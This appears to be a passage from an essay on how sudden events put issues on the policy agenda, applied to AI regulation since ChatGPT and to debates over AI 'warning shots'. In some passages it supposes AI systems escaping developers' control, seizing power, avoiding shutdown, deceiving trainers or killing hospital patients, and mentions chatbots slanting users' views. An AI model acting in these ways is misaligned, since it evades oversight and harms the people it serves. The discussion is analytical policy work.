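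These results are fairly reassuring about a company secretly trying to sway an election, but much less so about a consultation on AI. Every participant would discuss policy with a chatbot for the whole interview, which is much closer to the open conversation than to everyday use. An interviewer that only asked questions should have a far smaller effect than one that argued, but people who know little about a subject often want it explained, and a chatbot can explain it in a way that favours one side.

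Organisers could limit the danger by keeping the chatbot's messages short and publishing its instructions. They could also assign participants at random to models from different companies and compare the groups' answers. With 10,000 people for each model, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 1.4 percentage points between two groups, so a larger gap would suggest that at least one model was influencing people. The comparison would not reveal a slant that all the models shared.

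## How a sudden event moves an issue onto the policy agenda

A global consultation could give governments a well-supported set of proposals on AI, but governments don't act on most proposals for years, then adopt a few in a hurry. Political scientists have studied this pattern since the 1970s and explain it mostly by timing and by who is ready when a sudden event draws wide attention.

### Kingdon's three streams

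In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon carried out 247 interviews with people in Washington who worked on health and transport. He wanted to know why officials took up some subjects and ignored others that were just as serious. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that three processes, which he called streams, go on at once and largely independently of one another.

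The problem stream contains everything that competes for officials' attention. Officials learn about problems from statistics, complaints about existing programmes, and focusing events. The policy stream contains proposals, which researchers, lobbyists and legislators' staff pass around and revise. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from organised interests, and what Kingdon called the national mood, meaning officials' sense of what the public will accept.

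Kingdon thought that governments rarely notice a problem, then work out the options, then choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that people often have to produce a solution before anyone is interested in the problem, because attention moves on before they could develop one from scratch. A big proposal may need years of "softening", in which its supporters cut the cost, fix technical faults and get colleagues used to the idea. Officials may avoid a problem until they know something can be done about it.

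Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a policy window. Kingdon argued that they are joined by policy entrepreneurs, people who put time, money and reputation into a proposal and look for a problem to attach it to. In his words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". An entrepreneur can be an academic or a lobbyist, but according to *Travelling Far and Wide?*, which applies the theory to autocracies, at least one elected leader, such as the relevant minister, must be willing to assemble a majority for the idea.

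Some invented numbers show why windows are rare. Suppose officials pay serious attention to a problem in one month out of ten, a workable proposal exists half the time, and the politics are favourable in one month out of five. If these are independent, all three coincide with probability

$$0.1\times0.5\times0.2=0.01$$

or about one month in eight years. Advocates who keep a proposal ready all the time double the odds. In practice the streams are not fully independent, since a shocking event can change the national mood as well as draw attention to a problem.

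Policy windows also close quickly. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* summarises Kingdon's reasons: people think the problem has been fixed, they give up hope of progress, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or nobody can agree on a single proposal. Officials can easily believe they have fixed a problem, because passing a law or making an announcement feels like a solution whether or not it works. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, adds that interests opposed to change recover their strength and that a new crisis may draw attention away.

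### What Birkland counted

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland wanted a definition he could use to count cases. Under his 1997 definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It harms a particular area or community, or reveals possible future harm to one. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, which leaves officials and companies little chance to prepare their story.

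He included the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will get.

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured news coverage and testimony to congressional committees, and recorded whether each witness supported or criticised existing policy. He then examined how much attention in Congress depended on deaths and damage, the number of people affected, news coverage, the number of groups that joined the debate, and the tone of what they said.

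Hurricanes and earthquakes can do similar damage, but they led to different discussions. According to lecture slides by Birkland, witnesses who discussed a particular earthquake talked mostly about disaster relief; otherwise they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in both cases. Birkland attributes the difference to a community of seismologists and engineers who met between disasters and had a federal earthquake programme to defend and improve. Hurricanes had good forecasters but hardly any national group pressing for safer buildings, so each storm led to little more than requests for money.

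Environmental groups were ready to use oil spills to push for action, and pictures of birds covered in oil made the harm hard to deny. The *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

Nuclear accidents mobilised both supporters and opponents of nuclear power. Radiation is invisible, so people argued about what had happened as well as what to do. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, supporters could say that the safety systems had worked, while opponents could say that they had nearly failed. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) reports that groups often try to expand or contain an issue after an event.

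The amount of damage an event does is therefore a poor guide to what happens next. It matters at least as much whether organised people already have a demand ready, and whether their opponents are organised too. DeLeo and colleagues cite US school shootings as events that get enormous attention but seldom change policy, partly because each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. Support for stricter gun laws can jump after a shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month, according to *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*.

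### Why attention fades and why some policies jump

In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the American economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and fades in five stages. At first only experts worry about the problem. Then some event alarms the public, and people feel sure that the country can solve the problem. They gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest then declines, and the problem finally enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", as Cahn quotes him.

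Downs thought this happened only when most people are not suffering from the problem, when the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the subject stops being exciting. He also thought that organisations set up during the enthusiastic stage tend to survive it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested part of this on the American federal government and found that reorganisation peaked during or immediately after the period of greatest public concern. A short burst of interest can therefore leave behind an office whose staff keep working on the problem after public interest has faded.

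Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones asked why many policies hardly change for decades and then change completely. *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on their theory, starts from the fact that decision-makers cannot consider every issue at once, so they ignore most of them and leave each to a small group of specialists. Baumgartner and Jones call such a group a policy monopoly. It lasts as long as outsiders accept a favourable picture of the subject, its "policy image", and leave decisions to the usual committees and agencies.

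American nuclear power had a monopoly of this kind in the 1950s, when most people associated it with cheap energy and progress. Critics drew attention to its dangers and then took their case to courts, state governments and other congressional committees. Each new body that got involved made this positive image harder to maintain. By the time of Three Mile Island, orders for new reactors had almost stopped.

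Institutions can make the jumps in policy bigger. A law has to get past committees, two chambers and a president, and any of them can block it, so pressure may build for years without effect. When the pressure finally overcomes the resistance, policy changes more than the latest news would justify. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, True, Jones and Baumgartner found that this friction accounts for most of the pattern in their data on American policymaking.

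Advocates blocked by one institution can try another. Baumgartner and Jones observe that most of the action in tobacco policy came from new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others then copied.

### Six meanings of "policy response"

People who disagree about whether an event "worked" often have different outcomes in mind. A senator's speech and a fine are both responses to an event, but only the fine will matter to a company.

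| Outcome | Who has to act | How it can come to nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Journalists and politicians | Another subject replaces it |
| Hearings | A committee | No bill follows |
| Voluntary pledges | Companies or governments | Signatories drop out or interpret them loosely |
| A new body | A minister or president | A successor closes it or changes its purpose |
| Binding law | Usually a legislature | Exemptions, delay or repeal |
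| Enforcement | An agency or court | It lacks staff, evidence or nerve |

Outcomes lower in the table generally take longer, need more people to agree, and are harder to undo. But governments do not have to go through them in order. If a suitable law already exists, they can enforce it before holding any hearings.

Even a binding law passed after a crisis may not mean that anyone learned from the crisis. DeLeo and colleagues examined eleven laws that Congress passed in response to COVID-19 in 2020, including one worth about two trillion dollars. Nearly all provided relief, paid for testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes, and none tried to prevent the next pandemic.

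### ChatGPT and the rules of 2023

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its release in November 2022. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and then the open letters appeared. These events gave officials a reason to think about AI. Many officials had also tried the chatbot themselves, which is close to what Kingdon meant by personal experience. Bruce Reed, a White House aide who worked on AI, told the Associated Press that President Biden had seen fake pictures of himself and that a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI villain had unsettled him further.

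Enforcement came first in Italy, where the data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data. The company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and an age check. The authority could act so fast because it was applying a European privacy law from 2016.

China was the first large country with binding rules written for generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text and images. It published a draft in April, and the final rules took effect in August. Among other things, they required chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so the content of a response matters as well as its speed.

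In the United States, Congress held hearings, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine closed forums with executives, researchers and campaigners, but no major law followed. Senate witnesses in May had already disagreed about how to regulate AI, and the forums produced no proposal that a majority could support. Republicans controlled the House and Democrats the Senate, so even an agreed proposal would have been hard to pass.

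The White House could act without Congress. In July it announced voluntary pledges by seven companies to test their models for dangers before release and share information about risks, and eight more companies joined in September. On 30 October Biden signed an executive order that went further. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to report when they trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and to share the results of safety tests. It also gave agencies dozens of tasks on civil rights, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Several of the ideas were ready beforehand. When ChatGPT came out, the White House had already published a "blueprint" for rights in automated systems, and a federal standards agency was finishing a guide to managing AI risk that Congress had ordered in 2020.

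Britain changed course within months. In March its government published a plan to encourage AI and rely on existing regulators rather than a new law. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warned in the Financial Times about a race to "God-like AI". By June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced a summit, and Hogarth was leading a new government taskforce on the most advanced models. Hogarth fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur, and Sunak was the elected leader who took up the idea.

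The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding, but Britain turned the taskforce into the first AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models, and the United States announced one of its own. Both governments set up these new bodies near the peak of official interest, much as the 1985 study of Downs's cycle would lead us to expect.

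### The European exception

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for systems that screen job applicants, for example, and had nothing specific on general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute and others lobbied for the Act to cover these models. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, EU governments agreed on a text that covered general-purpose AI, so the chatbot cannot have been the reason for including it.

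ChatGPT made large models much harder to leave out of the EU's AI Act. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on their developers. In November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies like France's Mistral. Negotiators kept the binding rules in the deal they reached on 8 December, with extra duties for the most powerful models. Under the Act, any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to be in that group.

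Cairney and Zahariadis write that in American politics people often attach a favoured proposal to a bill already in progress. Europeans did the same with their AI bill, which was more than a year and a half old when ChatGPT came out and had yet to go through final negotiations between the EU institutions. Members of Congress had no such bill. Chatham House similarly argues that crises speed up existing procedures but rarely create new ones.

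### What happened to the rules by 2025

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months. Republicans called it a hindrance to innovation that imposed left-wing ideas in their 2024 platform. A president can cancel a predecessor's order as easily as sign a new one, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Companies had been reporting to the Commerce Department under the order, but a rule to make the reports regular was still a draft.

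On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones and had apparently cost much less to develop. A week later Nvidia, which designs most advanced AI chips, lost almost 600 billion dollars of market value in a day. People who wanted faster AI development were ready to use this sudden, widely visible event to support their case.

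At an international summit in Paris in February, Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. Both institutes kept testing models, which fits Downs's point that organisations tend to outlast the enthusiasm that produced them, but their governments had given them new priorities.

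With Congress stuck, Californian legislators turned to state law, as tobacco's opponents had. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over serious harm. Several AI companies, investors and prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered models based on their size rather than on whether they were used dangerously, and that it might give the public false confidence.

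Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. It has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirement. Wiener got a law by giving up the parts that companies most disliked, which is an example of Kingdon's softening.

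The European rules lasted best. Duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, though the Commission could not enforce them for another year. By 2025, many European politicians were more worried about falling behind economically than about dangerous models. In February the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI, and in November it proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses. It left the duties for general-purpose models largely alone. Repealing them would have required another law, backed by the Parliament and a large majority of governments.

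Nearly all of Kingdon's reasons for a window closing appear in this history. Pledges and an executive order let officials feel they had dealt with the problem, Congress could not settle on one proposal, and an election replaced the people in charge. Downs's cycle fits less well. He expected the public to lose interest, but the share of Americans who worried about AI barely moved after 2023. Politicians changed much more than voters did, at little electoral risk because few people voted on the issue. AI also doesn't meet Downs's condition that the issue no longer be exciting, since new models renew the excitement every few months.

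### A popular product instead of a disaster

Birkland based his theory of focusing events on disasters such as hurricanes and oil spills. ChatGPT is an unusual example because it killed nobody and most of its users liked it. DeLeo and colleagues checked COVID-19 against the parts of Birkland's definition, and the table adds ChatGPT to that comparison.

| Part of the definition | COVID-19 | ChatGPT |
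|---|---|---|
| Sudden and relatively rare | Rare but not sudden | Sudden for the public, less so for AI researchers |
| Does harm or reveals possible harm | Yes | Little harm at first, but it suggested future harms |
| Harm falls on one area or community | No | No |
| Public and policymakers learn together | No, officials knew first | Yes, more or less |

Like a pandemic that killed millions, ChatGPT's release does not fit the narrower definition of a focusing event very well, though Kingdon's wider definition includes it as a powerful symbol. Unlike a symbol, a disaster produces victims, and an inquiry can establish what failed and recommend how to fix it. Nobody could hold an inquiry into ChatGPT's release, because nothing had gone wrong. People had to decide for themselves what the problem was, and they thought of cheating at school, lost jobs, fake news and human extinction. That helps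 to explain why Biden's executive order dealt with so many different subjects.

A new product can also create enthusiasm for a technology. Baumgartner and Jones distinguish attention that comes from enthusiasm, which tends to lead governments to build up an industry and leave it alone, from attention that comes from criticism, which tends to lead them to restrain it. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in Seoul. Within days the South Korean government announced about a trillion won ($860 million) for AI research. ChatGPT aroused both enthusiasm and criticism, so it gave an opportunity to influence policy both to people who wanted to regulate AI and to people who wanted to win a race to develop it. By 2025 the latter group held the US presidency.

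The theory still explains fairly well why an issue gets attention and when, but it is less helpful in explaining which direction policy then takes. Unlike an oil spill, which hardly anyone would want repeated, an impressive AI system can persuade a government that it needs a better one.

### Recognising the event afterwards

A deeper weakness of the theory is that people usually call something a focusing event after policy has changed, and then use the event to explain the change. Any law has some striking event in the years before it, so this kind of explanation is almost impossible to disprove.

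Suppose that 20 accidents in some industry meet Birkland's definition and that new laws follow four of them. The chance of a new law after an accident is then one in five, but someone who studies only those four accidents will conclude that accidents produce laws. Judging the effect of accidents also requires knowing how often such laws pass in comparable periods without an accident. If they pass in one such period in ten, an accident doubles the chance of a law, but most accidents still don't lead to one.

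Birkland guarded against the mistake by choosing events based on their features and then looking at what followed. Many writers are less careful. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's book or later accounts of his theory, but only 334 had abstracts that described applying or testing the theory. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, finds that most scholars apply Kingdon's ideas superficially, and sees the flexibility that made the ideas popular as a weakness too.

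Hindsight can exaggerate the effect of a sudden event. Orders for new American reactors had collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, which is easily blamed for ending reactor construction. Similarly, the EU Council's December 2022 draft of the AI Act included provisions on general-purpose AI that were negotiated before ChatGPT's release, so policymakers' attention to the subject should not be credited to ChatGPT alone.

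Two AI stories before ChatGPT made headlines around the world, but neither led to a significant law. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not release the full version of GPT-2, a predecessor of ChatGPT, because people might use it to produce disinformation. In June 2022 a Google engineer told the Washington Post that the company's chatbot was sentient. These stories arguably revealed possible harms about as clearly as ChatGPT did, but the public could not try either system. That may be why ChatGPT had more effect, though such an explanation is easy to produce in hindsight.

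A fairer test would be to predict which outcome will follow an event, from which government and by what date. A prediction in December 2022 that ChatGPT would lead to a binding American law on advanced AI within three years would have been correct if it referred to a California law, but not if it referred to an act of Congress.

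## What discussion before a crisis can and cannot prepare

In debates about AI, a warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that sharply raises concern about worse ones. Many people who want strict rules on advanced AI doubt that governments will adopt them before a warning shot happens. They disagree about how much one would help and whether anything people do beforehand would make a difference.

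### The case for expecting a warning to help

Losing control of an AI system sounds like science fiction to most people, and legislators find it hard to justify expensive rules against something that has never happened. After an incident, they can act on something that has happened rather than on a forecast. Amodei has written that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". An incident that served as a warning could provide that evidence and also open a policy window.

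Accidents also teach engineers things they could not have worked out in advance. Investigators reconstruct air crashes in detail, and manufacturers change their aircraft as a result. Some AI researchers expect similar chances to learn, because AI systems are very good at some tasks and bad at others. A system could be capable enough to try to escape its developers' control but bungle the attempt. Companies also replace their models every few months, so a model with aims of its own might act before it was likely to succeed, because its successor might not share those aims.

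### How a warning can fail

A warning may never come from the kind of system people most need to be warned about. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent system trying to take control would not make clumsy mistakes. Any early disaster would therefore involve a weaker system, and companies could blame the disaster on that weakness. If a terrorist tricked a chatbot into helping with a bioweapon, its developer could say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick.

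They also doubt the comparison with aviation. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular parts of the spacecraft. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong.

A warning may also come too late. Once hospitals, banks and armies depend on a system, switching it off may be so disruptive that everyone prefers to patch it. A disaster can also take up a government's attention. During a severe pandemic, ministers would have little time for AI policy, while companies might go on developing AI at nearly the usual pace.

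People may mistake a real warning for a minor fault. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power, so no harm followed. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his colleagues to alert other plants, but the alert did not go out in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. The operators there made the same error, and about half the reactor's core melted.

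Finally, governments may draw the wrong lesson. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans concluded that they had to catch up, much as South Korea's government did after AlphaGo's victory. Yudkowsky and Soares mention how officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an opportunity to invade, although Iraq had little to do with the attacks. They take this as a sign that politicians could use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence, but it suggests at least as strongly that a response prepared in advance may not fit the event.

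COVID-19 is the usual example of a wasted warning. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argued that the world's response fell far short of what was needed to prevent a worse pandemic. Research that makes viruses more dangerous continued, even though nobody could rule out that a laboratory accident had caused the pandemic. Commenters on the post replied that governments had managed harder things, such as slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and destroying most chemical weapons.

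COVID did eventually lead to some action. In *Caring, the problem within*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson credits an executive order by President Trump with finally moving against such research in the United States, though he notes that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia did not follow. In May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began, members of the World Health Organization adopted an agreement on pandemics. If dangerous AI arrives within a few years, a response that slow may do little good.

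### Eight conditions

Researchers who favour halting the development of more capable AI list eight conditions an event would have to meet to bring about effective rules on superintelligence. The table applies these conditions to two disasters often raised in this debate.

| Condition | What has to happen | Pandemic caused with AI's help | AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
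| Likely | The event occurs | Plausible | Plausible |
| Timely | Governments can still prevent something worse | Doubtful, as the pandemic may overwhelm them | Plausible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes | Yes, if daily life stops |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time | Yes | Doubtful, if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | It changes what people believe | Yes | Doubtful, as people expect more attacks |
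| Attribution | People see AI as the cause | Doubtful | Probable |
| Backlash | People turn against developing AI | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Response availability | A good policy is ready, with advocates in place | Depends on preparation | Depends on preparation |

Either disaster might not turn people against AI, because it would also be an argument for more capable AI. Doctors would use AI to look for a vaccine, and security teams would use it to find the flaws that attackers exploit. Military uses are even less likely to provoke a backlash, since generals who see AI help an army win usually want more of it.

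Disrupted routines affect public reaction more than physical damage does. In 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security field remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing computers of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut down its pipeline as a precaution, although the attackers never touched the pipeline's controls. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-eastern United States, and the White House became involved.

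### Knowing a warning when it comes

Suppose an AI system runs intensive-care equipment in many hospitals, calculates that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died, and kills several thousand of them by different methods. One hospital would blame a power cut, another would blame a faulty software update, and a family might suspect murder. By the time investigators had traced the deaths to the AI, many people would have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story.

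Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people recognise a warning only if they already know roughly what it would mean. ChatGPT surprised people because nearly everyone had assumed that computers could not talk like that. Experiments in which AI models deceived their trainers had much less effect, partly because experts argued in public about what the results meant. On this view, a disaster will persuade mainly people who have already heard about the risks, so campaigners are mistaken if they expect it to replace talking to the public.

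The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen makes a more basic objection in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* He calls the term circular, because people who promise to take a risk seriously after a warning shot are promising to be convinced by whatever convinces them. Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so the danger tends to look amateurish. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. The users knew it could not carry out the threats, so many people found them funny, and Microsoft treated the behaviour as a bug to patch.

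The objection is a good one as long as nobody says beforehand what would count. But people can say. In a study by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues, sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1 per cent. They would raise it to 1 per cent if evaluators found an AI system that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That multiplies the odds by about ten. Someone who started at 10 per cent and gave the finding the same weight would end up at

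$$\frac{0.1\times10}{0.1\times10+0.9}\approx0.53$$

or 53 per cent. The two would agree entirely on how strong the evidence was and still disagree about whether to stop AI development.

Institutions can also write down thresholds in advance, though somebody still has to judge whether a system has crossed them, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over the July models showed. It would also help to record what would not count as a warning. Otherwise, campaigners who spend years teaching people to recognize warnings may teach them to see one in any bad news about AI.

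### How much preparation could add

Some invented odds show why a warning is an unreliable plan. Suppose a suitable event has a 70 per cent chance of occurring at all. If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that it comes in time, then a 50 per cent chance that people understand it, and then a 40 per cent chance that governments respond with a fitting rule. The chance that everything goes right is

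$$0.7\times0.6\times0.5\times0.4=0.084$$

or about 8 per cent. Discussion beforehand cannot do much about the first number, but it might improve the last two. If it raises both to 70 per cent, the result is

$$0.7\times0.6\times0.7\times0.7\approx0.21$$

Preparation then makes success about two and a half times as likely, though the plan still fails nearly four times in five. Even with perfect understanding and a perfect rule, the chance of success could not exceed 42 per cent, because the event might not happen or might come too late. Outside evaluations and protection for whistleblowers could make it more likely that the event comes in time, by revealing problems sooner.

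Several events would give governments more chances. If three occurred and each independently had an 8.4 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 23 per cent, slightly higher than for a single event that people had prepared for. But the events would probably affect one another. People might learn from the first or, as with Sydney, get used to it.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

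Nuclear power is a useful test, because a small accident there came seven years before a large one.

The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 released very little radiation, yet about 140,000 people left the area. Twelve days earlier *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened in American cinemas, so the news seemed to fit a story many people already knew. In a New York Times poll, 36 per cent of respondents thought the accident would produce a mushroom cloud, although a power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb.

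A presidential commission blamed the accident largely on poor training and on an industry and regulators that had focused on large equipment failures and neglected small ones. Within nine months of the accident, the industry had founded an institute that inspected plants and compared their performance, which put pressure on the badly run ones. No treaty followed, because the accident had harmed no other country, but it led the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to work on guidelines for how countries should share information and help each other if an accident crossed a border.

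The agency published its *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* in January 1984 and its *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* a year later. Neither was binding. In *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia* (1986), Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, who worked at the agency, wrote that such guidance tended to sit unused, and that officials were glad to have it but thought they would probably never need it. Experts had drafted model agreements on emergency help as early as 1965, but the only such agreement between the agency and a group of countries was still a Nordic one from 1963.

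The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing for nearly three days, while radioactive material drifted across Europe. On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for two draft treaties, one on notification and one on assistance, that would take the existing guidelines into account. According to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries began work on 21 July and agreed on both texts by 15 August. The agency's members adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

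The notification treaty follows the earlier IAEA guidelines closely. Under both, a country must report an accident "forthwith" if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could be "of radiological safety significance" in the other country. The guidelines list seven kinds of information that the country should provide, including the time of the accident, the nature of the release, the weather and any protective measures. The treaty includes all seven and adds the cause of the accident and the predicted behaviour of the release.

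Chernobyl did change the scope and legal force of the rules. The guidelines were advice to neighbouring countries, and in practice they applied if a plant's emergency planning zone crossed the border. No such zone around Chernobyl would have reached anywhere near Sweden, where workers at a nuclear plant detected the fallout. The treaty covers any country that an accident may physically affect, however far away. The Soviet Union had helped to write the guidelines and then ignored them, but the treaty made the duty binding. When a reporter asked what difference that would have made in April, the agency's head, Hans Blix, said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation," according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

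It is less clear that the treaty would have made the Soviet Union report the accident sooner. The head of its delegation blamed the delay on a failure to realize how large the accident was and that contamination would cross the border. The treaty still leaves those judgements to the country that has the accident.

Having a draft ready may also have limited what governments considered. The Los Angeles Times reported that the conference put off proposals to include nuclear weapons accidents and to lower the threshold for reporting. The Netherlands wanted countries to voluntarily report any accident that required an emergency response outside the plant. Blix called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". Binding rules on reactor safety took until 1994. There was no comparable draft for those rules, but they were also harder to agree on, so the lack of a draft explains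 only part of the delay.

Chernobyl also shows that governments can adopt some useful rules without all eight conditions being met. The governments that adopted the treaties had not turned against nuclear power. Most delegates thought it indispensable and hoped the treaties would restore public confidence in it. Governments that want more AI might likewise support a duty to report AI accidents, though they would not support a ban on superintelligence.

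The notification treaty has lasted, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties. But a major disaster does not guarantee another treaty, even when an experienced institution is in place. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, which had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA's members agreed only on a non-binding action plan.

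### Two debates without a disaster

Communities have sometimes made rules for a new technology before anyone was hurt. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Two years earlier, biologists had asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments in case altered bacteria spread disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held crowded public hearings, and in July the city council called for a three-month pause in the riskier work and later extended it.

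The city manager then appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nun who was a nurse, a structural engineer, a doctor, and a former mayor who sold heating oil. None of them did this kind of research. They spent months questioning scientists on both sides and staged a debate between them.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under federal guidelines, with extra precautions such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city oversight committee. Its members wrote that science could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". The council turned the recommendations into law a month later. Congress debated several bills on the subject in those years but passed none.

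The city revised its law in 1981 to deal with commercial laboratories, and a local biosafety committee was still issuing permits decades later. Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. Settled rules may have reassured companies, though many would have come anyway to be near Harvard and MIT. The board only had to decide whether the research endangered public health, not whether companies should own altered organisms or whether scientists should alter people.

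Britain's committee on human fertilisation and embryology had to address the moral questions directly. The government set it up in July 1982, four years after the birth of the first baby conceived outside the body, and chose the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead it. Its 16 members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian, and hundreds of organisations and citizens sent them evidence.

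The members disagreed about whether an embryo deserved full protection from the moment of fertilisation. In 1984 the majority proposed a compromise that would let licensed researchers keep a human embryo alive for up to 14 days, about when the first trace of the future body appears, and make it a crime to keep one alive longer. Three members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research.

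Parliament came close to rejecting the compromise. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents delayed it until it ran out of time. Scientists and patients campaigned for the next five years, and in 1990 Parliament wrote the 14-day limit into law and created an authority to issue licences. The limit lasted for more than three decades, and other countries copied it. It was easier to accept because for most of that time it barely restricted researchers, who first grew human embryos for nearly 14 days in 2016.

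Another of the committee's recommendations, a ban on agencies that arrange surrogate births for profit, became law much faster. In January 1985 Kim Cotton, a British woman, gave birth to a child that an agency had paid her to carry for a couple abroad, and newspapers covered the story for weeks. Parliament banned the agencies that July. This was partly because the ban was less controversial than embryo research, but the Cotton case also sped it up, and the committee had already written the recommendation.

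Both groups dealt with work that their own governments could control. Cambridge could close a laboratory within its boundaries, and Britain could refuse a licence. Neither had to worry much that a rival would gain a decisive advantage by continuing the work, which is the main objection to slowing AI. Their success is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary people can reach a workable judgement before a disaster than that competing governments would act on one.

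### The costs of starting early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma that governments face with new technology. They can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city in 1900 could easily have planned its streets to limit cars, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to cities. The effects were clear by 1960, but by then people had chosen homes and jobs that depended on driving.

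People who start preparing early risk preparing for the wrong danger. The biologists of the 1970s feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause epidemics. Further research suggested that the risk was much smaller than feared, and federal officials began relaxing the guidelines in the late 1970s. The nuclear industry had prepared for a large pipe to burst, but a small valve caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Similarly, AI rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power could fail to cover a dangerous model trained with less.

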